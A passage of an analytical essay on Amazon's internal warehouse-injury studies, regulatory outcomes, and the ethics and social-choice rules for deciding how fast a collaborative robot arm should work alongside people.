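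Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses of more than 1,000 employees, because its own buildings in that comparison average 1,400 employees. Comparing warehouses of similar size is reasonable, but Amazon employs 39% of all US warehouse workers and probably an even larger share of those in very large warehouses, so this benchmark may consist largely of Amazon's own buildings.

### Project Soteria

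In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses suddenly fell to 40% below the 2019 level. Amazon set up a team, Project Soteria, to find out why. The team had data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible causes, including disciplinary write-ups. According to documents the Senate HELP Committee obtained, injuries were most strongly related to the number of orders at a site, the number of items each person handled per hour and the total weight each person lifted.

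Amazon had also changed its rules that spring. It stopped monitoring work rates in early March, paused speed-related write-ups two weeks later and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The analysts concluded that the pause in write-ups had helped reduce injuries, and that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, and the analysts suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause.

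These estimates are open to challenge. So much changed within a few weeks that it is hard to separate the effects of the individual rules from each other or from those of the pandemic. A write-up may also be more a sign of injury than a cause, since a worker who falls far behind the expected rate may already be in pain. And a worker with a sore back and plenty of time off can stay home for two days without reporting anything, which lowers reported injuries by more than actual ones.

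Still, Amazon's managers rejected the team's first proposals for other reasons. Soteria had asked the company to keep the pause in speed-related discipline while the research continued, and apparently to test more generous time off at some sites. According to a team report from August 2020, leaders turned this down "in favor of more granular recommendations", which were to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or late deliveries. When Amazon resumed write-ups that October, it did limit them to the slowest 3%, as the team had suggested, but it later returned to 5%.

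The analysts then turned to what they called the "injury-productivity trade-off", looking for the highest rate the company could ask of workers while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. For pickers at robotic sites, that rate was 341 items an hour instead of 282. To keep injuries from rising at that speed, Amazon would have had to staff its sites fully and increase unpaid time off more than sixfold. The plan also included many more write-ups. The committee found no evidence that the company adopted the plan.

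Capping injuries and then maximising speed turns any improvement in safety into extra output instead of lower risk for the worker. At the pump bench, a strain limit of 4 means the arm needs 58 seconds per pump and the bench makes 465 pumps a shift. Suppose the firm buys a bracket that lowers strain by one point at every speed. The arm will then speed up to 56 seconds per pump, which raises output to 482 pumps and returns strain to 4, so the worker's shoulder is no better off. With the original formula, which gives strain a weight, a one-point reduction at every speed doesn't change which setting is best, so the arm keeps its pace and the worker gets the whole benefit. PRO-MIND, which speeds up a robot as long as the worker's stress stays within a safe range, has the same structure as the Soteria team's second problem.

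### A limit of 1,940 picks

Around 2021, another Amazon team ran a study called Project Elderwand to find how many times a picker in a robotic warehouse could repeat the picking movement in a ten-hour shift before the load on the lower back became excessive. The team put the upper limit at 1,940 picks, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and more than 3,000 at some sites.

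The team estimated that keeping everyone to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints) by 19.1%. It also estimated that each additional 100 items per shift raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. These estimates are hard to reconcile. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 would cut the risk by only about 3% or 4% under the second estimate. The number of picks would also fall by 19.1%, so the analysts may have assumed that risk falls in proportion. The two estimates may also refer to different injuries. Either way, the benefit of the limit is much less certain than readers might assume from a figure as precise as 1,940.

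Soteria's 341 items an hour would come to about 3,070 in a shift, 58% above Elderwand's limit for the same job. The figures differ because the Soteria team asked what speed would leave the injury rate unchanged, while the Elderwand team asked what load a back can take. An engineer looking for a safe cobot speed could get either answer from the same workplace.

The Elderwand team proposed to enforce its limit with software that Amazon already had. Once an hour, a program called Mind & Body Moments suggests that workers stretch or breathe deeply for 30 seconds. Under the proposal, it would have tracked each picker's rate and stopped assigning items to anyone working too fast until they had taken a break. The team warned of a "huge operational impact" if the company introduced this at 25 sites at once. It planned a small trial first to look for disruption. The trial would have included too few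 people to measure any effect on injuries.

Amazon replied that the trial showed the forced breaks were ineffective. Its lawyers had given the committee a narrower explanation, citing testimony that the software could not, for technical reasons, hold people to the limit. If so, the trial tested a faulty enforcement tool, and the effect of picking fewer items is still unknown. Amazon could have lowered the expected rate instead, without new software. It kept the hourly suggestions, although an internal document said they had not been shown to reduce recordable musculoskeletal injuries.

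### When faster workers have fewer injuries

Soteria's later proposal is the closest of all to the choice at the pump bench, because it would have slowed the robots themselves. The team suggested a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a new shelving unit arrived, so that pickers and stowers got short rests. This would have been expensive. If a picker takes three items from each unit at 300 items an hour, a unit takes 36 seconds. A ten-second gap before every unit would make that 46 seconds and reduce the rate to about 235, a loss of more than a fifth. (The three items are an assumption, and a real picker would probably recover some of the loss by working faster between rests.)

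Amazon's leaders asked a second team, Core AI, to examine the evidence. This team of economists, engineers and scientists reported in 2022 that Soteria's methods were flawed and that faster workers had fewer injuries. Workers averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might have a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury", which it called frailty. It recommended halting the trial of slower robots, and Amazon did so.

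Core AI's result could be correct and still not show that a faster pace is safe. Suppose a healthy pump worker builds 480 pumps a shift and has a 2% chance of injury this year, while a colleague with a bad shoulder builds 420 and has a 6% chance. In the firm's records, the faster worker is the safer one, but speeding up the arm might raise their risks to 3% and 9%. The firm needs to know how a faster arm changes each worker's risk, and comparing the two workers at the same moment doesn't show that.

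The Core AI team acknowledged much of this. It could not follow individual workers over time, so it could not rule out that people had slowed down because they were already injured. One worker in Pennsylvania told the committee that his rate had dropped from 212 picks an hour to 55 after he hurt his shoulder. The team also had data on how fast people worked, but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work. It noted that people with high targets might rush and injure themselves more often.

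A cobot that learned from the same kind of records could make the mistake automatically. Its data would contain many fast, healthy workers and some slow, injured ones, so software that looked only for patterns would treat speed as protective. A firm that wants to know how speed affects injuries has to change the speed for the same workers and track the results, as the Soteria team wanted to do.

A third analysis, by Amazon's business intelligence staff, covered January 2017 to April 2022. It found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at the robotic sites for small goods, but a weak one or none in several other parts of the business. That would fit the idea that robots make working fast more dangerous by leaving people with a single repeated movement. But an Amazon witness later called the analysis unreliable because it left out factors such as how long people had worked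 there, and new workers could account for part of the pattern.

In its reply, Amazon calls Soteria an inaccurate document that it never used. It also argues that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster, but its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023. In the same passage, however, the company attributes the faster deliveries to moving products closer to customers and cutting out steps. A parcel can arrive a day earlier without anyone picking faster, so delivery times are a poor test of whether picking speed injures people.

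Amazon's objection to the committee's interviews is stronger. The staff spoke to 135 people out of a workforce of more than 800,000, and people with injuries had more reason to come forward. This objection doesn't apply to the internal documents, although the committee had only eight documents on the speed studies, and no emails. The 2020 rejections also came about two years before Core AI criticised the methods, and the recorded reasons were productivity and delivery times.

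### Changes that cost little output

Some of Amazon's measures suggest that workers and owners can both gain, even in a warehouse that runs on targets. Soteria tested job rotation at a site in Washington State between April and June 2021. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders. Their average rate initially fell from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start.

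If that result held up elsewhere, rotation would lower output for a few weeks. But the trial covered a single site for about three months, and there may have been few injuries to begin with, so the fall by half could be chance. The Senate HELP Committee saw no evidence that Amazon made this programme permanent, though the company has said publicly that it uses some form of rotation. The trial also shows how a firm can reject a good change by measuring too early, since a supervisor who had to justify the numbers after two weeks would have seen only the drop to 260.

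Software that assigns work can also make it easier on the body, for example by choosing a better shelf height, which doesn't reduce output. Amazon says its algorithms now direct people to pick and stow goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. Amazon's figures measure load rather than injuries.

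Core AI preferred holding more frequent short meetings for new workers to slowing the robots. The workers would meet every two weeks instead of once a month to watch videos about lifting technique, stretching and healthy eating. Amazon tested this in 2023 and concluded that it reduced musculoskeletal disorders among new workers. Several workers told the committee that nobody could lift as the videos showed and still meet the required rate. Amazon's conclusion and the workers' accounts could both be true if new workers learned something useful from the videos but applied only the parts that took no extra time.

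None of these measures required Amazon to lower its targets permanently. Amazon turned down the proposals that might have done so, which called for gentler discipline, longer gaps between shelving units or a limit on picks.

### Regulators and courts

Washington State tried to treat the pace of work as a safety violation. In 2022, its inspectors judged that 10 of the 12 work processes they examined at an Amazon warehouse in Kent created a serious risk of back, shoulder, wrist or knee injuries, partly because of the required speed. The state proposed a $60,000 fine, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022).

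Amazon contested this and three other citations, and in July 2024, after a long hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled for the company. By Amazon's account, the state had too little evidence that the pace of work was hazardous, Insurance Journal (2024) reported before the ruling became public. An appeals board upheld the decision that October, and the state said it would appeal to a higher court, according to The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial*.

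The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard weeks of testimony from both sides, including criticism of Soteria. The state failed to prove its case, but that does not prove the pace is safe. The ruling also shows how hard it is for an outsider to establish that a particular speed causes harm, even with access to witnesses and internal studies. It would be harder still for a single worker at a pump bench whose only evidence is a sore shoulder.

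In December 2024, shortly before the first of ten scheduled trials, the federal regulator settled with Amazon. The company agreed to assess the risk of strain injuries at its sites every year, look for feasible ways to reduce it and give workers a way to raise concerns anonymously. The US Department of Labor lists measures that Amazon had already introduced at various sites, including adjustable workstations, new conveyors and job rotation, but the list doesn't include a maximum rate. The agreement was to last two years, and either side could seek to end it after one. Amazon also paid a $145,000 penalty, equal to about two minutes of its 2023 profit, which the Senate committee puts at $36.9 billion. An owner who weighed only the fine against the cost of a slower line would not slow the line.

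In early November 2026, New York's labour department opened an investigation into Amazon's practices at JFK8, a New York City warehouse with about 6,000 workers. Their union had complained that the company was sidestepping one state warehouse law and ignoring another, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by the Open Society Foundations, which supports the union's campaign. Wajdy Bzezi, who had worked there since 2018, had a job that involved repeatedly grabbing items from a metal shelf. He developed a condition that locks the fingers and was off work for nearly a year and a half.

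### The French fine for measuring idle seconds

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, penalised Amazon for how it measured work rather than for the pace it set. On 27 December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's French warehouses, €32 million for an "excessively intrusive" monitoring system. Workers there scan each item they handle. The CNIL held that indicators of how long a scanner had been inactive were illegal and that a measure of scanning speed was excessive, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data for 31 days, for every employee and temporary worker. The decision rested partly on data minimisation, the European rule that a firm may collect only the personal data it needs, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring* (2024).

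Amazon disagreed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court reduced the fine to €15 million and overturned key findings. It held that some of the tools for tracking productivity in real time were lawful, PPC Land reports. A French employer can therefore monitor the pace of work in real time, within limits, but careless monitoring can still cost it far more than the $145,000 Amazon paid to settle the American injury cases.

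A cobot that learns a worker's preferred pace needs very similar data. It has to record when the worker takes each part, which at 1,800 parts a shift is about 38,000 timings in a month of 21 shifts. The intervals would show how fast the person works, when they slow down in the afternoon and how long they spend in the toilet. The pump maker could have the arm adjust itself during the shift and then delete the timings, keeping only the learned settings. But if those settings are stored under workers' names, a supervisor could still see that someone with a setting of 60 seconds per pump works more slowly than a colleague whose setting is 56.

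## Why each party might deserve a say

When Amazon's managers turned down Project Soteria's first proposals, they already had its findings on injuries. With better data, they might have learned how many injuries a slower pace would prevent, but not how much output was worth giving up to prevent them or who should decide. The pump maker has to answer the same questions when it chooses between the fast setting, at 56 seconds per pump, and the gentle one, at 60.

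Arguments about who should have a say often mix up whose knowledge to use, whose welfare to count and who has the authority to decide. These are clearly separate in a hospital, where the surgeon knows most about the operation, the patient decides whether to have it, and the hospital also has to consider the next person on the waiting list. At the pump bench, too, a good reason to ask someone for information may not be a reason to let them decide.

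### The owner's right to fill the gaps

The pump maker bought the robot cell, and the worker agreed to work there for a wage. Their contract probably covers hours and pay but not where the arm should hold out a part. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives an example of such a gap. A publisher orders a number of copies from a printer and later wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one. The paper calls this a residual right of control and more or less defines ownership as having it. By that definition, the pump maker decides where the arm holds out the part.

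A robot's reward, like an employment contract, has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards to contracts because engineers, like people who draft contracts, can't foresee every situation, and some of what people care about is too laborious or too difficult to write down. When the arm learns to deliver parts for a pump every 56 seconds, it sets a pace that neither the reward nor the employment contract specified.

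A firm benefits from having someone who can fill such gaps. If a customer orders a pump with a heavier housing, the firm can't renegotiate every contract before it changes the arm's path. But Grossman and Hart were explaining why companies buy one another, not what owners morally deserve. By their definition, owners keep whatever rights they haven't given away and the government hasn't taken, so a law or an agreement that gave workers control over the arm's speed would be consistent with it.

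The theory also gives owners a selfish reason to share control. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a coal mine manager who thinks of a better way to run the mine. A manager who owns the mine can use the idea and keep the gains. After a power company buys the mine, the manager needs its permission, and the company can demand a share of the gains. The manager then has less reason to look for ideas.

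At the pump bench, a worker on the gentle setting might find that turning the housing over first saves three seconds per pump. If the worker controls the pace, that adds up to 22 minutes of rest a shift. If the firm controls it, the firm can speed up the arm and make about 23 more pumps, so the worker may prefer to keep quiet about the trick. A robot that learns by watching might learn it anyway, unless the worker stops using it near the robot.

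Owners can also point out that they bear the losses. If the pumps don't sell, the firm may never recover the €66,000 it paid for the cell, while the worker keeps the wages already earned. This is a good reason to count the owner's interests, and people who bear losses tend to decide carefully. But the worker also bears risks, such as losing a job or the use of an arm, and can't spread them the way an owner can by investing in twenty companies.

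### Do wages already pay for the strain?

The owner's best argument is that the worker has already agreed to the strain in return for money. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces the idea that unpleasant jobs pay more back to at least Adam Smith in 1776. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential.

Suppose the worker would accept the fast setting for an extra €15 a shift. The fast setting yields 32 more pumps, which adds €160 in profit at €5 each. The firm can pay the €15 and keep €145, so both sides are better off. Anyone who minds the strain more can work for a competitor that runs its robot arms slowly. If the labour market worked like this, a worker who took the €15 and then demanded the gentle setting would be asking to be compensated twice for the same strain.

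The evidence for such wages is mixed. In 1980 the economist Charles Brown found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions" (quoted in *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality*). Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, still calls the theory a cornerstone of labour economics but says that estimates have had persistent credibility problems. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, blame the weak results on biased estimates, not on the theory. The extra pay may therefore exist even where economists have failed to find it, but the owner's argument holds only if it exists at this particular bench and is large enough.

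Extra pay for a risky job won't be large enough if the worker doesn't know the risk. A worker who expects tired arms will ask for less than one who expects an injured shoulder in ten years. Amazon's pickers could hardly have bargained over the findings of Project Soteria, which were in internal company documents.

The worker also has to be able to leave. Bender and Mridha point out that the standard theory assumes workers can always find a job without the unpleasant feature, and show that the extra pay is lower when workers risk unemployment. Suppose a worker who quits has a 10% chance of ending up unemployed, which would leave them €100 a shift worse off. That risk costs the worker €10 a shift on average, so the firm now has to pay only €5 extra to keep them, although the fast setting is as hard on the shoulder as before. At a 15% risk, the firm doesn't have to pay anything extra.

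A learning robot adds a problem, because its settings can change after the worker has agreed to the wage. If the arm gets a tenth of a second faster each week, someone who accepted a job at 60 seconds per pump in January will be working at 56 by October. The wage is still based on the January pace, and each week's change is too small to argue about.

Firms changed the pace of work long before robots could learn, but when a foreman speeds up a line, workers notice that day. A robot that learns may change the pace so gradually that they notice only months later. They can still ask for a raise, but by then they may have moved house for the job and learned skills that only this firm needs, which makes it harder to threaten to leave. In *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, Cetty doubts that clearer contracts would solve such problems, because contracts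 can state wages and hours but specify little about the pace and intensity of work, and workers may not have the power to refuse changes later.

The worker could in principle pay the firm to use the gentle setting, but that would cost €160 a shift, more than the €150 that someone earns in seven and a half hours at €20 an hour. Hart describes the same obstacle for a manager who values something more than an investor would gain by destroying it, but can't afford to pay the investor to leave it alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note more generally that even a perfect market gives little weight to people who start with little. A market can therefore lead to the fast setting even if comfort matters more to the worker than €160 does to the owner.

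### What the supervisor can see

The main reason to give a supervisor a say is that supervisors know about the other stations. Suppose the next person on the line tests the pumps, and 60 an hour is a comfortable rate. The bench worker prefers to start at 50 an hour and speed up steadily to 70 by the end of the shift. Over seven and a half hours this still comes to 450 pumps, and an arm that learns only from the bench worker will deliver parts at that rhythm. But the tester will have spare time in the morning and, by the end of the shift, only about 51 seconds for a test that should take 60.

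The supervisor might notice that a rack between the two stations would solve this. If the rack holds about 19 finished pumps when the shift starts, the tester can take 60 an hour all day, and the rack will hold 19 again when the shift ends. Both workers can keep their preferred rhythms, but someone has to look at both stations to think of it.

A supervisor who knows about the whole line can still be biased toward meeting its target. Someone who has to report the number of finished pumps every Friday will closely watch the queue in front of the tester, but has less reason to ask whether the tester's wrist hurts. The supervisor may honestly believe that a pace is reasonable because meeting the target requires it.

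The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) gives an example of pressure from above, though it concerns cameras rather than line speed. Two garment factories near Delhi had workers wear head cameras that recorded their work. A mid-level manager at one factory didn't know what the recordings were for and found it hard to motivate people to wear the cameras. Senior managers still phoned to ask why workers weren't wearing them for the whole shift. One worker, whose camera hurt her head, said her supervisor repeatedly told her to put it back on.

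Some supervisors push back, as several managers did in interviews with Curzi and colleagues. Even so, supervisors' knowledge is mainly a reason for the firm to ask them about queues, absences and delivery dates. It is also a reason to give them some authority, because if the tester goes home ill, somebody has to change the plan within minutes. But the firm can let a supervisor slow or reroute the line for a day without letting them decide how much weight to give a worker's strain.

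### The worker's body, knowledge and freedom

The simplest argument for giving the worker a say is that the worker's shoulder bears the strain, so the worker's welfare counts whoever ends up deciding. The worker also knows things that a supervisor or a camera can't easily detect, such as which housings are slippery and which reach starts to hurt after lunch. This knowledge is a reason to consult the worker, but it doesn't show that the worker should decide. The same is true of the supervisor's knowledge.

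In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a basis for giving workers authority. She asks readers to imagine a communist dictatorship that controls its citizens' work and much of their lives, and that they can leave only for another dictatorship. Most people would say these citizens are not free. She then argues that most American workers live under similar rule at work, which she calls private government because the people under it can't hold it to account.

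Cetty explains that the freedom at stake is freedom from someone else's arbitrary, unaccountable will. A person can lack this freedom even under a kind boss. At the pump bench, a considerate supervisor might leave the arm on the gentle setting for years, but if the supervisor can switch to the fast setting tomorrow without giving a reason, the worker's comfort depends on the supervisor's goodwill. Even with an arm that adapts perfectly to the worker, the worker still lacks this freedom if the firm can turn the adaptation off.

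Anderson suggests four remedies. Workers could find it easier to quit, the employer could have to follow published rules, workers could have basic rights no employer may override, or they could get a voice in running the firm. For the pump bench, these might mean a second employer nearby, a rule about when the firm may change the arm's speed, a limit on strain, or a say in choosing the speed. Anderson prefers giving workers a voice. According to Cetty, the other remedies depend on enforcement, and even when they work, they only stop employers from tyrannising workers and don't make employers answerable to them.

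Critics reply that people often accept unequal relationships, such as those in a church or a book club, and that a dissatisfied worker can quit. Cetty answers that a job matters far more than a book club, and that the economy is rarely at full employment. Critics also fear that limiting managers' authority would make firms less efficient. Cetty thinks it reasonable to assume that firms could run smoothly with some limits, but doesn't prove it. At the pump bench, a say over the handover point may not reduce output at all, but a say over the pace may reduce it by 32 pumps a shift.

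Cetty wrote this defence for a project of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. The project's premise is that workers and employers have unequal bargaining power. Anderson is also describing American law, under which most employers can fire people without giving a reason. The argument has less force where elected worker representatives can already challenge a manager's decision.

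Even in the United States, the person at the bench should not necessarily control the arm alone, because the tester has to accept the bench worker's pace and so has a claim to a say too. Anderson argues that power should be answerable to everyone under it, and a firm could not achieve that by giving control to whoever stands closest to the robot.

### When workers' preferences are a poor guide

The worker who leans forward to grab parts shows that people can prefer something that will hurt them later. Preferences can also be unreliable because people get used to bad conditions. Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox's welfare depends only on getting what it wants, keeping the grapes away does it no harm, even though it dislikes them only because it can't have them. Elster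 uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to what they can get, and asks why a just society should rely on them.

A worker who has never been able to pause the arm may stop wanting to. If the robot then asks which rhythm the worker prefers, the worker may truthfully answer that a constant one is best, and the software will learn that pauses have no value.

Some of these preferences should still count. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are rational, and that whether one is rational depends on how the person appraises it. One pump worker might say, "I got used to the steady rhythm and now I enjoy it." Another might say, "I gave up on breaks because there was no point in asking." Both would choose the same rhythm if asked to compare two, so the firm would have to talk to them to find the difference. It would learn more if it first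 gave them a working pause button for a few weeks.

When workers' preferences have adapted to their conditions, their choices are a less reliable measure of their welfare, but Anderson's case for giving them a voice is no weaker. If it were, a firm could remove the pause button, wait until workers stopped missing it and then claim that they were no longer fit to decide. Owners who ignore sick leave and supervisors who plan only to the end of the week are short-sighted too, and nobody concludes that they should lose their say.

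Workers also disagree with one another, as the early and late shifts do about the handover, so letting the workers decide requires a way for them to decide together.

Finally, customers are waiting for pumps, and everyone's job depends on selling them. The cost of the gentle setting depends on how many orders the firm has. If the firm can sell every pump it makes, the gentle setting loses it €160 a shift. If it has orders for only 450 pumps a shift, the fast setting would finish them half an hour earlier, saving €10 in wages at €20 an hour, or about two cents per pump. The gentle setting therefore costs the firm most when business is good and jobs are probably safe. When orders are scarce, two cents a pump could matter in a price war, but an owner who warns that a slower arm will close the factory should have to show the figures.

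### How a robot can use workers' knowledge against their wishes

The head cameras in the Delhi factories belonged to Egolab, a start-up that collects workers' knowledge by gathering footage of skilled hands for companies that build robots. Egolab offered factory owners free reports on their employees' efficiency in return for access, while the workers got a carton of mango drink. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* describes a sample report that picks out the "best worker" and the "worst worker" and estimates how much idle time people spend socialising.

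Egolab's documents say that workers volunteer, and its head of business operations told Scroll that the company had obtained consent "in our own way". Workers at one of the factories told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent. The India Forum, which published interviews with 20 workers from the two factories, reports that they were not told the purpose of the recordings. Many took the cameras off or kept removing them to spoil the footage, and the recordings stopped after two weeks. These workers had no authority over the project, but they could still refuse to share what they knew.

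Thousands of Indian factory workers have worn such cameras, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). Factories received payment for taking part, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that the goal is to train robots to take over the work. The robots may never manage it, and one tailor who spoke to Scroll doubted that a robot could ever stitch a coat properly. But if they do, the owners will get most of the benefit from skill that the tailors supplied. Hart's theory suggests that the tailors would also lose bargaining power, because they would be easier to replace.

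Individual consent would not fully solve this. Astha Kapoor, who directs the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, told Scroll that it doesn't matter whose hand is in the footage, since the resulting robot affects workers as a group. Kapoor therefore argues for collective rights over the data.

A cobot that learns preferences could use workers' knowledge in the same one-sided way. Suppose the pump maker's arm has an excellent model of the worker, including how the worker's reach slows with fatigue and which handover hurts. If the firm sets w, the weight on strain, to 0, the arm uses that model only to finish the next pump sooner, and chooses the fast setting. If the firm sets w to 4, the arm uses the same model to choose the gentle setting, and the worker's welfare counts. But the worker still has no authority over the arm if the firm can reset w to 0 without asking anyone.

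Even with perfect models of the worker, the tester, the supervisor and the owner, the firm would not know which w to choose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, note that people's assessments of their own welfare can't by themselves produce a coherent measure of what is good for the group. People also have to judge together which values to pursue, and some of them will disagree with the result.

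## Rules for combining conflicting preferences

The pump maker has to choose a pace even if people never agree on one. To combine several parties' preferences into one decision, it needs a procedure called an aggregation rule. Suppose eight workers take turns at the bench, and the arm can run at a slow, medium or fast pace (60, 58 or 56 seconds per pump). The table shows each person's utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the result is for that person, at each pace. The workers are like-minded, so one row covers all eight.

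| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Owner | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

These numbers are invented. The workers can tolerate the medium pace but not the fast one. The supervisor likes the medium pace because it keeps the next station busy without creating a queue, and the owner wants output. For now, we assume that the numbers are right and everyone is honest.

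### Counting people or groups

The obvious rule is to add up everyone's utility. The slow pace gets 8 × 1.0 + 0.2 + 0 = 8.2, the medium pace 7.0 and the fast pace 1.8, so the arm runs slowly. The rule counts each person equally, and the workers get the pace they prefer because there are eight of them. With four workers, slow and medium would tie at 4.2, and with three, medium would win by 3.5 to 3.2. Even if nobody's preferences changed, a firm that used this rule and cut its workforce from eight to three would speed up the arm for those who stayed.

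The firm could instead give each group equal weight, counting the workers as one group. The totals are then 1.2 for slow, 2.1 for medium and 1.8 for fast, so the arm runs at the medium pace. The owner now has as much influence as all eight workers together.

An owner who paid for the robot might want a larger weight. With weights of 0.1 for the workers, 0.2 for the supervisor and 0.7 for the owner, slow scores 0.14, medium 0.55 and fast 0.86, so fast wins. If the workers and the supervisor have equal weights, fast wins whenever the owner's weight is above about 43%.

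The same preferences can thus lead to any of the three speeds, depending on the weights. A well-known argument for using some kind of weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that a group's preferences must take this form if they meet the usual standards of rational choice under risk and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*). But his theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

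How much weight each person's answer should get depends partly on why the firm asks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper about training language models on human judgments, distinguishes three reasons: people may be giving evidence about a fact, exercising authority of their own, or standing in for the designer. If the pump maker asks which pace makes parts slip, it should give more weight to whoever has handled the most parts. If it asks because workers have a right to a say, a new worker's answer counts as much as a veteran's. If the workers are only standing in for the engineer, the engineer can overrule an answer that looks wrong.

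### Rules that don't add utilities

Three other well-known rules combine preferences without adding utilities. Here they are with one vote per group:

| Rule | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Borda count | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

Jean-Charles de Borda defended the Borda count in the 18th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Under this rule, each group gives 2 points to its favourite pace, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. The medium pace gets 1 point from the workers, 2 from the supervisor and 1 from the owner.

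Maximin picks the pace at which the worst-off group does best. The owner gets 0 at the slow pace and the workers get 0 at the fast pace, while the lowest utility at the medium pace is the owner's 0.4, so it picks the medium pace. The Nash product multiplies the groups' utilities, so one very low utility makes the whole score low. For the medium pace, the product is 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.28.

All four rules choose the medium pace, but that doesn't make it the fair choice. They agree largely because medium is nobody's last choice and because the table counts groups rather than people. If each of the ten people votes separately, the Borda count chooses slow, with 16 points to 11 for medium and 3 for fast. Maximin still chooses medium because it ignores how many people are in each position. The Nash product also still chooses medium, but only because the slow pace is worth nothing to the owner.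 If the slow pace were worth 0.2 to the owner, it would win, with a product over all ten people of 0.04 to about 0.02 for medium.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Adding utilities assumes that a gain of 0.3 means the same for everyone. Moving from slow to medium lowers each worker's utility by 0.3 and raises the owner's by 0.4, but nobody has measured a sore shoulder and a return on investment on the same scale. If the workers have five times as much at stake as the table shows, their row should be 5.0, 3.5 and 0. With equal group weights, the slow pace would then beat the medium pace by 5.2 to 4.9.

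Maximin compares how well off people are, though not their gains and losses. At the medium pace, it treats the owner, at 0.4, as worse off than the workers, at 0.7. The owner may be less satisfied with the robot arm, but probably doesn't have a worse life. If the supervisor and the owner each start out 1 point better off than the workers, the lowest utility is 1.0 at the slow pace and 0.7 at the medium pace, so maximin chooses the slow pace.

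With the Nash product, these scales don't matter. Multiplying the workers' row by five multiplies every product by five and leaves the order the same. But the result depends on where zero is, which in bargaining theory is what each party gets if they fail to agree. If the arm stays on the fast setting when talks fail, any slower pace makes the owner worse off than no deal, so the owner has no reason to accept it. The rule favours whoever has the better fallback, and a firm that can choose the default setting can give itself that advantage.

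The Borda count needs only each party's order of preference, so nobody has to compare utilities. But it ignores how strongly people feel, so a step from first to second place counts the same for everyone.

Another approach is for the robot to consider users' reasons. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), each user is for, against or neutral about each option and can add arguments, which an algorithm uses to settle conflicts. A pump worker might argue that wet housings slip at the fast pace, while the supervisor might argue that the tester is waiting. The arguments make the dispute easier to follow, but someone still has to decide how much weight each one gets.

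All these rules also depend on the numbers or rankings that people supply. If the workers value the medium pace at 0.3 instead of 0.7, then with equal group weights medium gets 1.7 and loses to fast, which gets 1.8. The workers end up with the pace they like least because they honestly said that they dislike the compromise.

An error that large is possible. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without holding a settled opinion. They argue that researchers should check whether answers are real preferences before asking how to combine them. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on language models, the majority's judgment of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A worker who has never tried 58 seconds per pump for a full week may not have a stable utility for it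 either, though workers presumably know more about their own shoulders than these raters knew about unfamiliar prompts.

### Arrow's theorem

Voting on each pair of speeds seems to avoid most of these difficulties. If each group gets one vote, medium beats slow because the supervisor and the owner prefer it, and beats fast because the workers and the supervisor prefer it.

This can fail if one party's preferences change slightly. Suppose the medium and fast paces both require a second tester, but only the fast pace earns enough to pay for one. The owner then prefers fast to slow and slow to medium. Now slow beats medium (workers and owner), medium beats fast (workers and supervisor), and fast beats slow (supervisor and owner). This is known as Condorcet's paradox, because whichever pace the firm picks, two of the three parties prefer the same alternative.

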